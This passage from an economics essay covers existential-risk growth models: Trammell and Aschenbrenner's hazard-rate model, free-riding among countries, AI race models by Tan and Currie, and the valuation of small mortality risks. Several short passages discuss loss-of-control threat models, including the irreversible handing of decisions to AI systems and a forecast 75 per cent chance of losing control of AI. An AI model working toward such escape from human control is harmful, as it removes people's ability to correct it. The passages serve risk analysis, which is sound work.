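Here the constant δ̄ sets the overall level of danger. The exponent α is assumed to be above 0, so new technology raises the danger unless society sacrifices more for safety. β is assumed to be above 1, so each further sacrifice achieves less than the last. β is also assumed to be above α, so society can always lower the hazard rate by holding consumption still and putting all of its growth into safety. In the paper's simulation, α is 1 and β is 2. If A doubles and consumption stays the same, x halves, and the hazard rate is multiplied by 2 × ¼, so it halves too. If β were below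 α, only endlessly falling consumption could keep humanity alive.

The sacrifice, 1 − x, covers more than a safety budget, since it includes the consumption people lose when a government bans a risky process. Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on existential risk, estimated that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this figure greatly understates the sacrifice as they define it, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and many programmes that also guard against smaller disasters.

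At the best choice of x, slightly higher consumption must do exactly as much good as harm. When consumption rises by 1 per cent, the good is proportional to C^(1−γ). The harm is proportional to β·δ·v, because the hazard rate rises by β per cent and v is the value of everything humanity would lose. While technology is primitive, the good exceeds the harm even at x = 1. The planner sacrifices nothing, and the hazard rate grows by α times the growth rate g of technology. As technology advances, both the danger and the value of the future rise, until the harm catches up with the good. On that date, t*, sacrifices begin. From then on the two sides stay equal, which gives:

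δ = C^(1−γ) / (β·v)

### Why survival requires γ above 1

When γ is above 1, utility and the value of the future, v, both have upper limits. If the planner discounts the future at rate ρ, v can't exceed 1/(ρ(γ−1)), which is 100 when ρ is 2 per cent and γ is 1.5. As v approaches that limit, only rising consumption can still change the hazard rate. With γ = 1.5, each quadrupling of consumption halves the hazard rate. The hazard rate shrinks by a roughly constant percentage every year, so its sum over all future years is finite and humanity has some chance of surviving indefinitely.

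When γ is below 1, the value of the future grows without limit, as fast as C^(1−γ). The two cancel, and the hazard rate settles at a constant level above zero. Catastrophe is then eventually certain, however rich people become. With γ = 0.5 and the other parameters of the simulation, the hazard rate settles at 0.5 per cent a year, so humanity would survive about 200 more years on average. Across Lashkari's preferred range for γ, the long-run hazard rate falls from 0.7 per cent a year at γ = 0.3 to 0.2 per cent at γ = 0.8.

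At exactly 1, the hazard rate falls towards zero, but too slowly to prevent eventual extinction. With the same parameters, the rate after t years is approximately 1/t when t is large, so the chance of survival halves each time t doubles, for example between year 1,000 and year 2,000 and again by year 4,000.

This requirement is stricter than the condition for the value of life to rise faster than income, which needed a γ of only 0.8 in the last section's example. With a γ of 0.9, people would value life more and more relative to consumption, but extinction would still be inevitable. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say they concentrate on values above 1 partly because that case produces the important results and partly because studies such as Hall's support it. Whether the model offers any hope of avoiding extinction therefore depends on the value of γ, which the value-of-life studies have not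 settled.

### How quickly the danger falls

The simulation begins in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, so its 75th year is roughly the present. Technology grows by 2 per cent a year, ρ is 2 per cent and γ is 1.5. Trammell and Aschenbrenner choose δ̄ so that today's hazard rate is about 0.1 per cent a year, the figure Nicholas Stern used in his 2007 review of the economics of climate change. They choose other parameters so that sacrifices begin around year 100, partly to make the graph clear. In the simulation, humanity has about a 65 per cent chance of surviving from today onward.

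Applying the model's formulas to these parameters gives the approximate path below.

| Potential output, today = 1 | Years from now | Share consumed | Consumption, today = 1 | Hazard rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 1 | 0.11% |
| 1.6 | 25 | 100% | 1.6 | 0.18% |
| 10 | 115 | 33% | 3.3 | 0.11% |
| 100 | 230 | 8% | 8 | 0.07% |

A society that could produce ten times as much as today's gives up two-thirds of that potential output for safety, and its yearly risk is still about the same as ours. Yearly risk does fall after its peak, but very slowly, and more than nine-tenths of the cumulative risk still ahead comes after that peak.

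Next, Trammell and Aschenbrenner suppose that technology jumps ten years ahead today. Humanity skips a decade with a hazard rate a little above 0.1 per cent, and its chance of survival rises by about 0.7 percentage points. The gain is small because the danger lasts for centuries.

They also compare greater wealth with greater patience (a lower ρ) and find that proportional changes in the two have similar effects on policy. But in their model, well after sacrifices have begun, doubling potential output cuts the hazard rate by only about 13 per cent, while halving ρ cuts it by about 43 per cent. Greater wealth reduces the hazard rate less because the better technology behind it also brings new dangers.

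Faster growth has a larger effect if it lasts. In the long run, when γ is above 1, the hazard rate falls each year by:

g · (β−α)(γ−1) / (β+γ−1)

With γ = 1.5, the hazard rate falls at one-fifth of the growth rate. At 2 per cent growth it falls by 0.4 per cent a year and halves in about 173 years. At 20 per cent growth, the sort of rate that some models of full automation produce, it falls by 4 per cent a year and halves in about 17 years. The next table keeps α at 1 and β at 2 and varies γ.

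| γ | Years for the hazard rate to halve at 2% growth | At 20% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 728 | 73 |
| 1.5 | 173 | 17 |
| 2 | 104 | 10 |
| 3 | 69 | 7 |

At 20 per cent growth, humanity also spends a tenth as long at each level of technology, so the cumulative risk ahead drops from 0.43 to about 0.04 and the chance of survival rises from 65 to about 96 per cent. Explosive growth from AI would therefore seem to make survival much more likely.

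However, the model assumes that policy adjusts at once. At 2 per cent growth, the planner cuts the consumed share of potential output by 1.2 per cent a year, halving it every 58 years. At 20 per cent growth, the planner has to halve it roughly every six years. If society instead always consumes the share that would have suited its technology ten years earlier, the hazard rate is 27 per cent higher than under the best policy at 2 per cent growth, but eleven times as high at 20 per cent growth. The fast-growing society spends less time at each level of technology, but this barely makes up for the higher hazard rate. If the delay is longer than about eleven years, the fast-growing society runs more cumulative risk than the slow-growing one. A government could easily take eleven years to recognise a new danger, pass a law and enforce it.

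Growth can also be too slow. Permanent stagnation makes catastrophe certain, because the hazard rate never falls to zero. Growth that keeps slowing can have the same effect. With the simulation's parameters, if growth stops being exponential, technology has to increase faster than the fifth power of time for humanity to have any chance of surviving indefinitely.

### Danger from the act of inventing

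Some dangers, called transition risks, come from developing a technology rather than from living with it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a destructive one. Humanity faces this risk once per draw, however long it then lives with the result, so developing technology faster doesn't obviously reduce it.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the hazard rate depend on the speed of technological growth by multiplying it by the yearly increase in technology raised to an exponent ζ. If humanity moves through some range of technology twice as fast while x stays the same, the yearly hazard rate is multiplied by 2^ζ, but the passage takes half as long, so the total risk changes by a factor of 2^(ζ−1). With ζ = 1, the total stays the same. Jones's Russian roulette model makes this assumption, so only stopping before a dangerous draw can help. With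 ζ = 0.5 the total falls by 29 per cent, and with ζ = 1.5 it rises by 41 per cent. A value above 1 could be realistic if experimenters working in parallel have less chance to learn from each other's accidents.

Once the planner has begun sacrificing consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers transition risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ−1), which is 5 when β is 2 and γ is 1.5. The threshold is this high because the planner responds to the added danger from faster invention by cutting consumption further. Before sacrifices begin, the threshold is only 1. In the simulation they have not yet begun, so the stricter threshold applies now. However, Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the abrupt start of sacrifices unappealing. A small change to the formula would let some sacrifices begin while the hazard rate was still rising, as they plausibly have in reality.

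The threshold of 5 also depends on safety measures being able to cover several experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases can protect against ten risky projects for about the same cost as one, whereas ten laboratories need ten sets of protective equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge this and draw only limited lessons from this part of the model.

Later versions give more space to the conflict between the two kinds of risk. In the abstract of the December 2025 revision of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) write that earlier work wrongly assumed that stagnation was perfectly safe. They say the growth rate that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high", and below that rate people don't have to choose between consumption and survival. According to a passage from the revision quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a newsletter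 article for business readers, the safest growth rate may be finite if transition risk rises more than proportionally with the speed of experimentation, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

An invented example shows how an intermediate growth rate can be the safest. Suppose state risk is 0.1 per cent a year at any growth rate, while transition risk is 0.01 per cent a year at 2 per cent growth and rises with the square of the growth rate. The total risk over a tenfold rise in potential output is then lowest at a growth rate of about 6.3 per cent, where the chance of catastrophe is 7 per cent. The chance is about 12 per cent at both 2 per cent growth, where most of it comes from state risk, and 20 per cent growth, where most of it comes from transition risk. Nobody has measured how transition risk varies with the speed of growth, so the actual safest rate could be far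 above or below 6 per cent.

The December 2025 argument is more cautious than the one from 2020. In the later versions, Aschenbrenner's claim that growth leads to safety holds only up to a certain speed.

### Is there really a time of perils?

The philosopher David Thorstad questions whether the danger will ever pass. Carl Sagan, Derek Parfit and Toby Ord have all suggested that humanity is living through a "time of perils", an unusually dangerous period that will end in lasting safety if people survive it. The value of preventing a catastrophe depends on whether they are right. If the hazard rate stays at 0.5 per cent a year, preventing a catastrophe today adds about 200 years on average. If the rate falls fast enough, prevention may allow a future with no fixed end. According to a *Summary* of Thorstad's paper on this problem, *High Risk, Low Reward*, future centuries may be better than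 this one, but high risk makes people less likely to reach them. Thorstad complains that defenders of the time of perils have mostly asserted the idea rather than argued for it.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that the idea of a time of perils lacked a strong defence, and they offer their model as one. In the model, people with ordinary preferences become willing to pay more for safety as they get richer, so the argument doesn't depend on predicting which inventions will save humanity. Thorstad criticised an earlier draft, but they think the current model withstands his criticism. Danger now comes from the technology that society has, whereas in the 2019 draft it came from total consumption. This is an improvement, because a country doesn't need high consumption to possess a dangerous virus. Their reply shows that a time of perils can follow from standard assumptions, though it can't show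 that the world meets them.

The assumption that the exponents never change is doubtful. If today's safety measures are weak and future ones are strong, β may be below α now and above it later. An economist who measured both today would then wrongly conclude that humanity was doomed. The economist could instead be too optimistic if later technologies turned out to be harder to control than nuclear weapons.

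The order of inventions matters too. A world that develops broad vaccines before it learns to engineer viruses is safer than one that does the reverse, yet both could have the same A. Society might also reduce the danger by switching to safer products, without consuming less. The prediction that richer people would choose to sacrifice more for safety still holds under most such changes to the model, but the shape of the hazard curve may change.

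### When nobody turns towards safety

The later fall in risk depends on someone noticing the danger and having the power to respond. Neither is guaranteed if developers fix an AI's values too early, the failure that Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner describe in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They think competition will push people to hand their most important decisions to AI systems, since firms that keep slower human judgement will lose to firms that don't. They also expect the handover to be irreversible, because AI abilities grow so much faster than human ones.

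In the simulation, if the planner responds, the hazard rate is 0.11 per cent a year when potential output is ten times today's, and the chance of a catastrophe by then is about 15 per cent. If x instead stays at 1, the hazard rate reaches about 1.1 per cent a year and the chance of a catastrophe is more than a third. Wealth is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from whether the planner acts on the wish for safety that wealth creates.

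Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their results assume the best possible policy, and they give an example of what can go wrong without it. Safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, as treaties and institutions might, while technology can accelerate. At the original pace of technology, the measures keep up and cumulative risk is finite. If technology grows sufficiently faster, the measures fall behind, cumulative risk becomes infinite, and the chance of survival drops to zero. This does not happen if the safety measures accelerate along with technology.

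Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore hold that slowing technology would lower the total state risk only if policy failed badly and for a long time. Readers will disagree about whether that describes the present. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, whose 2024 work Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite, argue that governments spend far too little on reducing existential risk, even by conventional standards that discount the future. A government may also leave the cost of prevention to others, a problem the model omits because it has a single planner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner stress that the model is not an argument against regulation, since growth in the model improves safety largely by bringing strict regulation sooner.

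### Eighteen months instead of centuries

The Kuznets models describe a change over decades or centuries, but some forecasters expect the most dangerous part of AI development to take less than two years. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models such a period for an AI laboratory that divides its growing computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. The period runs from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that dominates top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. The main numbers come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that puts the period at 18 months and the chance of losing control of AI at 75 per cent if development goes at full speed. These figures are judgements, and other forecasters give much lower ones. Gan discloses that Anthropic's Claude, an AI system, helped to derive and check the algebra.

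Gan's model includes both state risk and transition risk. As in the Kuznets models, slower development prolongs the state risk and leaves the transition risk unchanged. Delay can still help, because safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later risk. In Gan's example, a 12-month pause at the start adds only 0.018 to cumulative risk, because early AI models aren't very dangerous, while the knowledge gained cuts the remaining cumulative risk from 1.39 to 0.49. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 40 per cent. Gan tuned the productivity of safety research to reproduce the AI Futures Project's 40 per cent, so the calculation shows how a pause could work but isn't evidence that it would.

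At the tuned productivity, one month of safety research at the usual 5 per cent of computing power removes 8.3 per cent of all later danger. The wealth effect would achieve less in 18 months. In the long-run formula with γ = 1.5, 20 per cent growth over that period would reduce the hazard rate by about 6 per cent in total, assuming that policy adjusted at once.

If safety research is much less productive than Gan assumes, though, even a long delay does little to reduce the risk. A regulator might promise to keep the monthly risk below about 5 per cent and delay no AI milestone by more than a year. Gan calculates that no rule can achieve both if productivity is less than 57 per cent of the tuned value, and nobody knows the true figure.

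*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) examines when safety work should happen and who should give up computing power for it. The Kuznets models put most of the sacrifice late, when people are rich. Gan finds that a laboratory should take the most computing power from customers early, relative to what they still receive, because knowledge gained early protects against more of the danger to come. In the baseline case, this cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the starting risk is lower. Customers give up services worth 11.5 per cent of what they would have received over the 18 months.

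Gan attributes the difference from the growth models to three assumptions. The regulator gives lost services equal weight whenever the loss occurs, the danger ends after the 18 months, and learning depends on the share of computing power that goes to safety, not on the amount. Gan also values customers' services by their square root, which is equivalent to a γ of 0.5. Giving up a fixed share of them therefore reduces welfare more as AI improves, whereas with γ above 1 it reduces welfare less as people get richer.

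The assumption that the danger ends after 18 months matters most for the luxury argument. Gan makes it because an expert-level AI that people still controlled might help them control its successors. If it didn't help and the danger continued for decades, the wealth effect would have time to raise spending on safety.

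## Models with many payers: free-riding, rivalry and neglect at higher incomes

Gan's regulator and the planner in the Kuznets models both choose for everybody, but in reality some two hundred governments decide separately how much to spend on preventing catastrophes, and firms and voters make their own choices. Carl Shulman, who researches catastrophic risk, objected to Aschenbrenner's early draft for this reason. He wrote that treating policy as one collective choice between consumption and danger is "assuming away approximately all of the problem". A commenter quoted this approvingly under leopold's (2019) *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the forum post in which Aschenbrenner announced the draft.

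Shulman compares what a planner choosing for the whole world would do with what countries have done. The planner would spend nothing on detonating nuclear bombs in war, so there would be no arsenals. After the SARS outbreak it would have prepared well enough to stop Covid-19, and it would pay for far more research on renewable energy than the world does. Shulman attributes the difference to two problems. Most of the benefit of one country's caution goes to other countries, and countries take risks because they fear each other. Higher incomes affect these problems very differently.

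### Ten countries and one shared danger

Free-riding means leaving others to pay for a public good. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that larger groups fall further short of buying as much of the good as their members want.

Suppose the world has ten equal countries with 100 million people each. As in the earlier examples, everyone consumes $40,000 a year, and a year of life is worth five years' consumption. A person with 50 years left then has a VSL of $10 million. A disease-monitoring network would lower everybody's chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, preventing 1,000 expected deaths in each country. That is worth $10 billion to each country and $100 billion to all ten together. If the network costs $50 billion, the world should build it, but no country would build it alone.

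Sharing the cost equally would leave every country better off, since each would pay $5 billion for a benefit of $10 billion. But if the network can be built in parts, each country's $5 billion buys a tenth of it, which is worth only $1 billion to that country, so each would rather keep its money whatever the others do.

Now let consumption rise tenfold in all ten countries.

| γ | Value of the network to one country after growth | Value to all ten after growth | One country after growth, compared with all ten before | Growth needed for one country to match the old total |
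|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1,180 billion | $11,800 billion | 12 times | 3 times |
| 1.5 | $403 billion | $4,030 billion | 4 times | 4 times |
| 1 | $146 billion | $1,460 billion | 1.5 times | 7 times |
| 0.5 | $59 billion | $590 billion | 0.6 times | 18 times |

With γ = 2, one selfish country now values the network 12 times as highly as the whole world did before, and would build it alone even at a price of $1 trillion. With γ = 1, it values the network only slightly more than the whole world did before. With γ = 0.5, one rich country still values the network less than the ten poorer countries did together.

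In every row, though, one country would still pay only a tenth of what the ten together would now pay. At γ = 2, the countries used to pass up shared measures costing between $10 billion and $100 billion, and now they pass up those costing between $1.2 trillion and $11.8 trillion. Growth therefore makes people safer if most useful measures are cheap, but helps much less if the important ones get more expensive as the world gets richer. Even a measure that one country would buy alone may be delayed, because each country can wait for another to buy it.

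The example also assumes that any country's money is as good as any other's. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett classifies global public goods by whose effort determines the outcome. One rich, capable country could deflect an asteroid for everyone. Eradicating a disease depends on the country that does least, so growth elsewhere helps only if somebody pays that country to take part. Other goods, such as the non-use of nuclear weapons, require restraint, which costs little money and which one country can't exercise for another.

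### The Kuznets curve without a planner

In the discussion of Aschenbrenner's post, Philip Trammell, who supervised the draft, suggested comparing faster growth with better coordination, by modelling safety spending that each country chooses for itself. A rough version follows from the later model of Trammell and Aschenbrenner. Suppose that n equal countries each choose how much consumption to sacrifice, and that the hazard rate depends on their average sacrifice. Each country bears the full cost of its own sacrifice and counts only an nth of the benefit, so the balance that a single planner would strike becomes:

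δ = n · C^(1−γ) / (β·v)

The other symbols mean the same as in the planner's version. With ten countries and the simulation's parameters, the long-run hazard rate is about six times as high as under the planner, but it falls as fast because γ is above 1. The ten countries reach any level of safety about 460 years later than the planner would, and humanity's chance of surviving from today onward drops from 65 per cent to around 10 per cent.

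Free-riding therefore doesn't eliminate the wealth effect in this model, but the effect usually comes too late to help. The calculation leaves out treaties, which could lower the hazard rate, and rivalry, which could raise it.

### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the United States does too little to protect even its own citizens from catastrophes. They count only disasters that kill at least 5 billion people and concentrate on nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. Using Toby Ord's estimates of 5, 3 and 10 per cent for these risks over a century, they get a combined risk of at least 17 per cent, or about 1.85 per cent a decade. On these figures, an average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the risk of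 dying in a car accident.

The proposed measures would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. Most of the money would go to biology, including vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause pandemics, better protective equipment, and a network that monitors wastewater for unfamiliar genetic material. AI safety and governance would receive up to $10 billion, and nuclear measures would receive up to another $10 billion.

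Shulman and Thornley claim that the package would cut the risk of global catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Even if the government pays everything up front, gets the whole benefit ten years later and discounts it at 7 per cent a year, the highest rate that federal guidance uses, the benefit is $646 billion. About $517 billion of that goes to Americans already alive. With the assumptions they find more reasonable (a cut of 0.5 percentage points, $11.8 million per life and a 3 per cent discount rate), the benefit is about $8 trillion, more than 20 times the cost.

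The weak point is the assumed size of the reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a thousand worlds like ours and to agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. On their cautious assumptions, the package's benefits match its costs if it removes about a thirtieth of the decade's risk. If Ord's risk estimates are ten times too high and the package still removes the fraction of risk that Shulman and Thornley assume, the cautious benefit falls to $65 billion and the package fails the cost-benefit test. On their preferred assumptions, the benefit would still be about $800 billion.

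For pandemics, their argument does not need forecasts of unprecedented events. By one estimate, Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than their biological measures would cost. A pandemic that bad has happened about once a century, so that cut would remove a fifth of the risk, which seems plausible for a programme that large.

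If this case is roughly right, free-riding between countries can't be the main reason for American neglect, because the programme is worth buying for its benefits to Americans alone. It does explain why countries would pass up more expensive measures. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a $1 trillion programme that cuts the risk by another 0.1 percentage points, which is too expensive for the United States on their cautious figures but worthwhile for a coalition that shares the cost.

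They blame the neglect of cheaper measures on problems within countries, where people struggle to imagine a global catastrophe, politicians gain little from preventing one, and few citizens have a reason to campaign for it. The $400 billion package costs about $1,200 per American and is worth about $2,000 to each. But a citizen who paid her $1,200 alone would buy one part in 330 million of the package and get back far less than a cent. In the ten-country example with γ = 2, a threefold rise in income was enough to make one country pay what the whole group once would have, but this citizen would have to become about 13,000 times richer before paying voluntarily made sense. Growth can't plausibly solve free-riding among individuals, so the government has to tax them. Its own reasons for neglecting prevention therefore matter.

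### Low weight and no weight

Because voters rarely reward prevention, a government might give deaths in a catastrophe less weight than road deaths, say a fiftieth as much. In the ten-country example, a $5 billion measure worth $10 billion to one country would then count for only $200 million, and the government would turn it down. After tenfold growth, the government would buy the measure if γ is 2, because it would count for $23.6 billion, but not if γ is 1, because it would count for only $2.9 billion.

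Greater wealth can therefore more than offset a low weight, but it doesn't end the neglect. The rich government with γ = 2 keeps its citizens safer than before, but it would still turn down a $100 billion measure worth $1.2 trillion to them. It still falls short of the cost-benefit test by a factor of 50.

Growth doesn't raise spending by payers who give a risk zero weight. Some officials don't believe that an engineered pandemic can happen, or are sure that it won't happen before they leave office. Tenfold growth at γ = 2 multiplies the value of life by 118, but their valuation stays at zero. People who don't yet exist can also get zero weight, since they neither vote nor pay. Richer citizens might contribute more on their behalf if they already care about them. Shulman and Thornley calculate that $5 a year from each American would cover $1.65 billion of spending on projects such as refuges,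 where a few survivors could restart civilisation after a disaster. But citizens who would pay nothing today because they don't care about distant generations have no reason to start when they get richer. Shulman and Thornley propose to change this by making longtermist arguments to the public. If that worked, spending would rise even without growth.

A country can also give some dangers more weight than others. The United States spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019, so it does not ignore pandemics, but its leaders may give no weight to dangers that have never occurred.

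The weight might also shrink as the danger grows. According to Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), *The Economics of p(doom)* describes a paradox in which a higher risk of extinction makes people more impatient, because they are less likely to be alive later, and so less willing to invest in reducing the risk. If growth brings danger as well as money, the added danger would then offset part of the wealth effect.

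### Rivalry

Free-riding countries spend too little on protection, and rival countries also spend on things that add to the danger. Shulman argues that the fear of being conquered or left behind can motivate this spending however rich a country is. If he is right, the argument from diminishing marginal utility leaves out much of the problem, because states are not building weapons to consume more.

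Whether he is right depends on what a country expects to lose. A government might consider a weapon that would add 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe that kills its whole population, but cut the yearly chance of losing a war by 3 percentage points. If defeat would kill a tenth of its people, the weapon would save three lives on average for every life it takes. The gain and the loss are both counted in lives, so the value of life cancels out, and the government would build the weapon at any income.

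Suppose instead that defeat would kill nobody but would leave people a fifth poorer for the rest of their lives. At today's income, with γ = 2, avoiding that loss is worth about 0.75 per cent of consumption, while the extra risk of death is as bad as losing 0.5 per cent, so the government goes ahead with the weapon. After tenfold growth, avoiding the loss is still worth 0.75 per cent, but the risk of death is now as bad as losing 5.9 per cent, so the government abandons the weapon. Wealth can therefore calm a contest over money or markets, but not one in which both sides fear being killed. It probably wouldn't calm a contest over independence either, if people value their independence as much as their lives.

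Some of these problems have little to do with money. Shulman and Thornley's package includes nuclear measures such as taking American missiles off hair-trigger alert, restoring limits on intermediate-range missiles, and keeping AI out of nuclear command systems. Together these would probably cost no more than $10 billion over a decade, which the United States could easily afford today. The obstacle is that each side worries about what its rival would do. Shulman and Thornley concede that experts disagree about how such measures would affect the risk.

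Tan, a financial economist, models a race between two players to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do all the cognitive work people can. If either player deployed an AI that turned out to be catastrophic, both would suffer equally. Tan argues that the size of the catastrophe therefore does not affect when the players decide to deploy.

In an invented example, winning is worth 100 to a player, and a deployed AI brings an expected loss of 200 to both players, whoever deploys it. If the other player is certain to deploy, waiting gives −200. Joining the race with an even chance of winning gives −150, as long as the second deployment adds no further danger. Joining is better by 50, and this would still be true if the expected loss were 20,000. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of conditions in which players deploy even though they expect to lose by it,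 and finds that the region gets wider as the possible catastrophe gets worse. Richer players who put a higher value on their lives would therefore race just as hard.

The same numbers also allow a peaceful outcome. If your rival holds back, deploying gives you 100 − 200 = −100 and waiting gives you 0, so you wait too. Tan reports a similar result in a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), where cooperation becomes stable once the loss from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that the players in that model decide before the race begins, whereas the players in his already expect the rival to speed up. Wealth matters before the race begins, because with γ above 1 it raises the value of staying alive relative to the consumption the winner would gain. It could therefore help two countries keep an agreement not to race, but not once each is sure that the other will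 break it.

Tan's result depends on the strong assumptions that the player who comes second gets almost nothing and that the danger doesn't depend on who deploys or how many do. If a second reckless laboratory adds to the danger, the harm from the catastrophe no longer cancels out completely. Tan's remedies work without anyone getting richer. One makes developers liable for the full harm to both players, and the other shares the winner's prize with the loser. Liability works only as a deterrent, since nobody could collect damages after an extinction.

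Wealth could make races worse by adding participants. Shulman and Thornley point out that the actors who most underestimate a danger are the most likely to go ahead. If each actor able to build a dangerous system has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one does so is about 10 per cent with two actors and 40 per cent with ten. Growth that lets more states and companies afford the project would increase the danger, even if each of them valued life more than before.

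### Races that stop when the racers are rich

*Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026), a draft bachelor's thesis, puts two competing teams into Jones's simplest model of an AI that brings fast growth but might end humanity. The team that uses more AI wins, and the loser consumes a fixed fraction less than the winner. As AI makes both teams richer, the extra consumption from winning matters less to them, while the risk to humanity from overtaking stays the same. Eventually the team that is behind prefers losing to taking that risk.

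In the draft's main example, the loser gets 30 per cent less, γ is 1 and the leader has a small head start. The table adds the result for γ = 2, calculated from the draft's general formula.

| γ | Consumption when a planner stops | Risk of extinction under a planner | Consumption when the race stops | Risk of extinction in the race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 times higher | 33% | about 1 million times higher | 75% |
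| 2 | 1.6 times higher | 4% | 3.6 times higher | 12% |

The racers stop, but at γ = 1 only after consumption has risen a millionfold, and people in the model would have been better off without AI. (The draft lists the chances of survival at γ = 1 as 0.67 and 0.25 per cent, but its formula gives 67 and 25 per cent.) The derivation also seems to omit the extra growth the trailing team would get by using more AI to overtake. Including it raises the risk in the race to about 91 per cent at γ = 1 and 15 per cent at γ = 2.

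Currie assumes that the loser loses only consumption, as in the example of the war that leaves people a fifth poorer. This assumption almost guarantees that wealth calms the race. He bases the modest loss on Japan, whose GDP per person had reached about 77 per cent of the American level by 1980, 35 years after its defeat. Japan's recovery would not reassure leaders who expect to lose their country or their lives. Currie doubts that the mechanism would matter much in a real race, where he expects rising danger to deter racers more than shrinking prizes would. He also finds it hard to imagine American promises of shared growth persuading China to hold back.

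A second model in the thesis gives each team a budget for capabilities and another for safety. The leader can deter the other team by pulling further ahead or by making its own AI safer, because the other team has less to fear from losing to a safer AI. Safety spending in the race can therefore exceed what a planner would choose even though the race is riskier, so a larger safety budget doesn't necessarily mean less risk.

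These models show which assumptions produce restraint, but none has been fitted to an actual arms race, and none allows players to misjudge the danger in different ways. They give no good reason to expect rich rivals to stop racing on their own.

### Who gets the money

In the examples so far, everyone's income rises together, but AI may concentrate the gains. Suppose average consumption rises tenfold because a tenth of the population becomes 86.5 times richer while everyone else becomes 1.5 times richer. With γ = 2, the amount the median person would pay for a small cut in risk rises by a factor of only 2.4, compared with 118 if everyone had shared the growth equally. A government that follows the median voter would hardly change its policy.

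Adding up everybody's willingness to pay gives the opposite result, because the rich tenth would pay so much that the total rises about 900 times. A government that taxed the rich according to what safety is worth to them could fund enormous programmes, but the rich may prefer to buy protection they don't have to share, such as a well-stocked shelter. Average income is therefore a poor guide to public spending on safety unless it is clear who pays and who decides.

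Inequality between countries can make free-riding less of a problem. If one of the ten countries becomes ten times richer, it accounts for about 93 per cent of the value that all ten put on the network, so it will pay for nearly everything worth having. It could also pay poorer countries to take part. Shulman and Thornley mention the United States paying other governments large fees for permission to monitor their water supplies, which they class among the policies too expensive for voters today. A much richer country might find the fees trivial.

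Inequality makes a race more dangerous in one respect. Currie finds that the poorer a laggard is, the harder it races, because extra consumption matters more to it. A bigger lead still usually makes the race safer, since the laggard is less able to catch up, but the laggard's poverty offsets part of that gain.

### What protection costs

AI could also make protection cheaper, for example by designing vaccines faster or spotting unusual infections automatically. If the price of the $50 billion network fell to $5 billion, each of the ten countries would find it worth buying alone at today's incomes. A tenfold fall in price has the same effect on that decision as a threefold rise in income at γ = 2, or a sevenfold rise at γ = 1. Lower prices would have this effect even if safety were not a luxury, so they should count as a separate cause.

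If the price instead rises in line with incomes, the network will cost $500 billion after tenfold growth. One country would still buy it at γ = 2 but not at γ = 1.5, where free-riding would return. AI might also make attacks cheaper, and an attacker needs to succeed only once, as in Jones's argument about weak links.

### Whether institutions keep up

Even a government that wants to follow its citizens' preferences has to find out what they are and write them into its rules. Some American agencies do this when they set the value of preventing a death. The Environmental Protection Agency adjusts its value for inflation and for growth in real incomes, and by 2021 that value was about $12.2 million.

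Health care is a worse example. American researchers often judge treatments by whether they cost less than $50,000 per year of healthy life gained. Shulman and Thornley note that this threshold became prominent in the mid-1990s and that nobody has updated it for inflation or higher incomes. Updating it would raise it above $100,000. At $100,000, the benefit of their package is about $412 billion on cautious assumptions, just above its cost. At the old threshold, the benefit would be half that, and the package would fail. If the threshold stays fixed, whether the package passes does not depend on how much wealthier people have become.

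As in the Kuznets simulation, delay does more harm when growth is faster. With γ = 2, a value of life that is ten years out of date is too low by a factor of about 1.5 if incomes grow by 2 per cent a year, and by a factor of about 45 if they grow by 20 per cent.

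## What richer people and countries pay for ordinary safety

Nearly every result in the models depends on γ. The most direct evidence about its value is what people already pay to avoid ordinary dangers, such as work accidents, illness, car crashes and floods. If the value they place on avoiding these dangers grows faster than their incomes, the luxury argument has some support outside the models.

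### Putting a price on small dangers

Employers usually have to pay more to fill more dangerous jobs. In a wage study, economists compare the pay of thousands of workers, allow for differences in education and experience, and estimate how much extra pay goes with extra danger. If workers on $60,000 a year earn 1 per cent more for each additional 1 in 10,000 chance of dying that year, they accept $600 for that risk, which implies a VSL of $6 million. Economists can also estimate a VSL from what people pay for safety equipment such as helmets.

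Researchers can instead ask people what they would pay for a small cut in a risk. Surveys can cover any danger researchers describe, but respondents don't have to pay anything. *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment*, a 2025 report from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, reviews both methods. It reports that American agencies have mainly relied on market behaviour and European ones on surveys.

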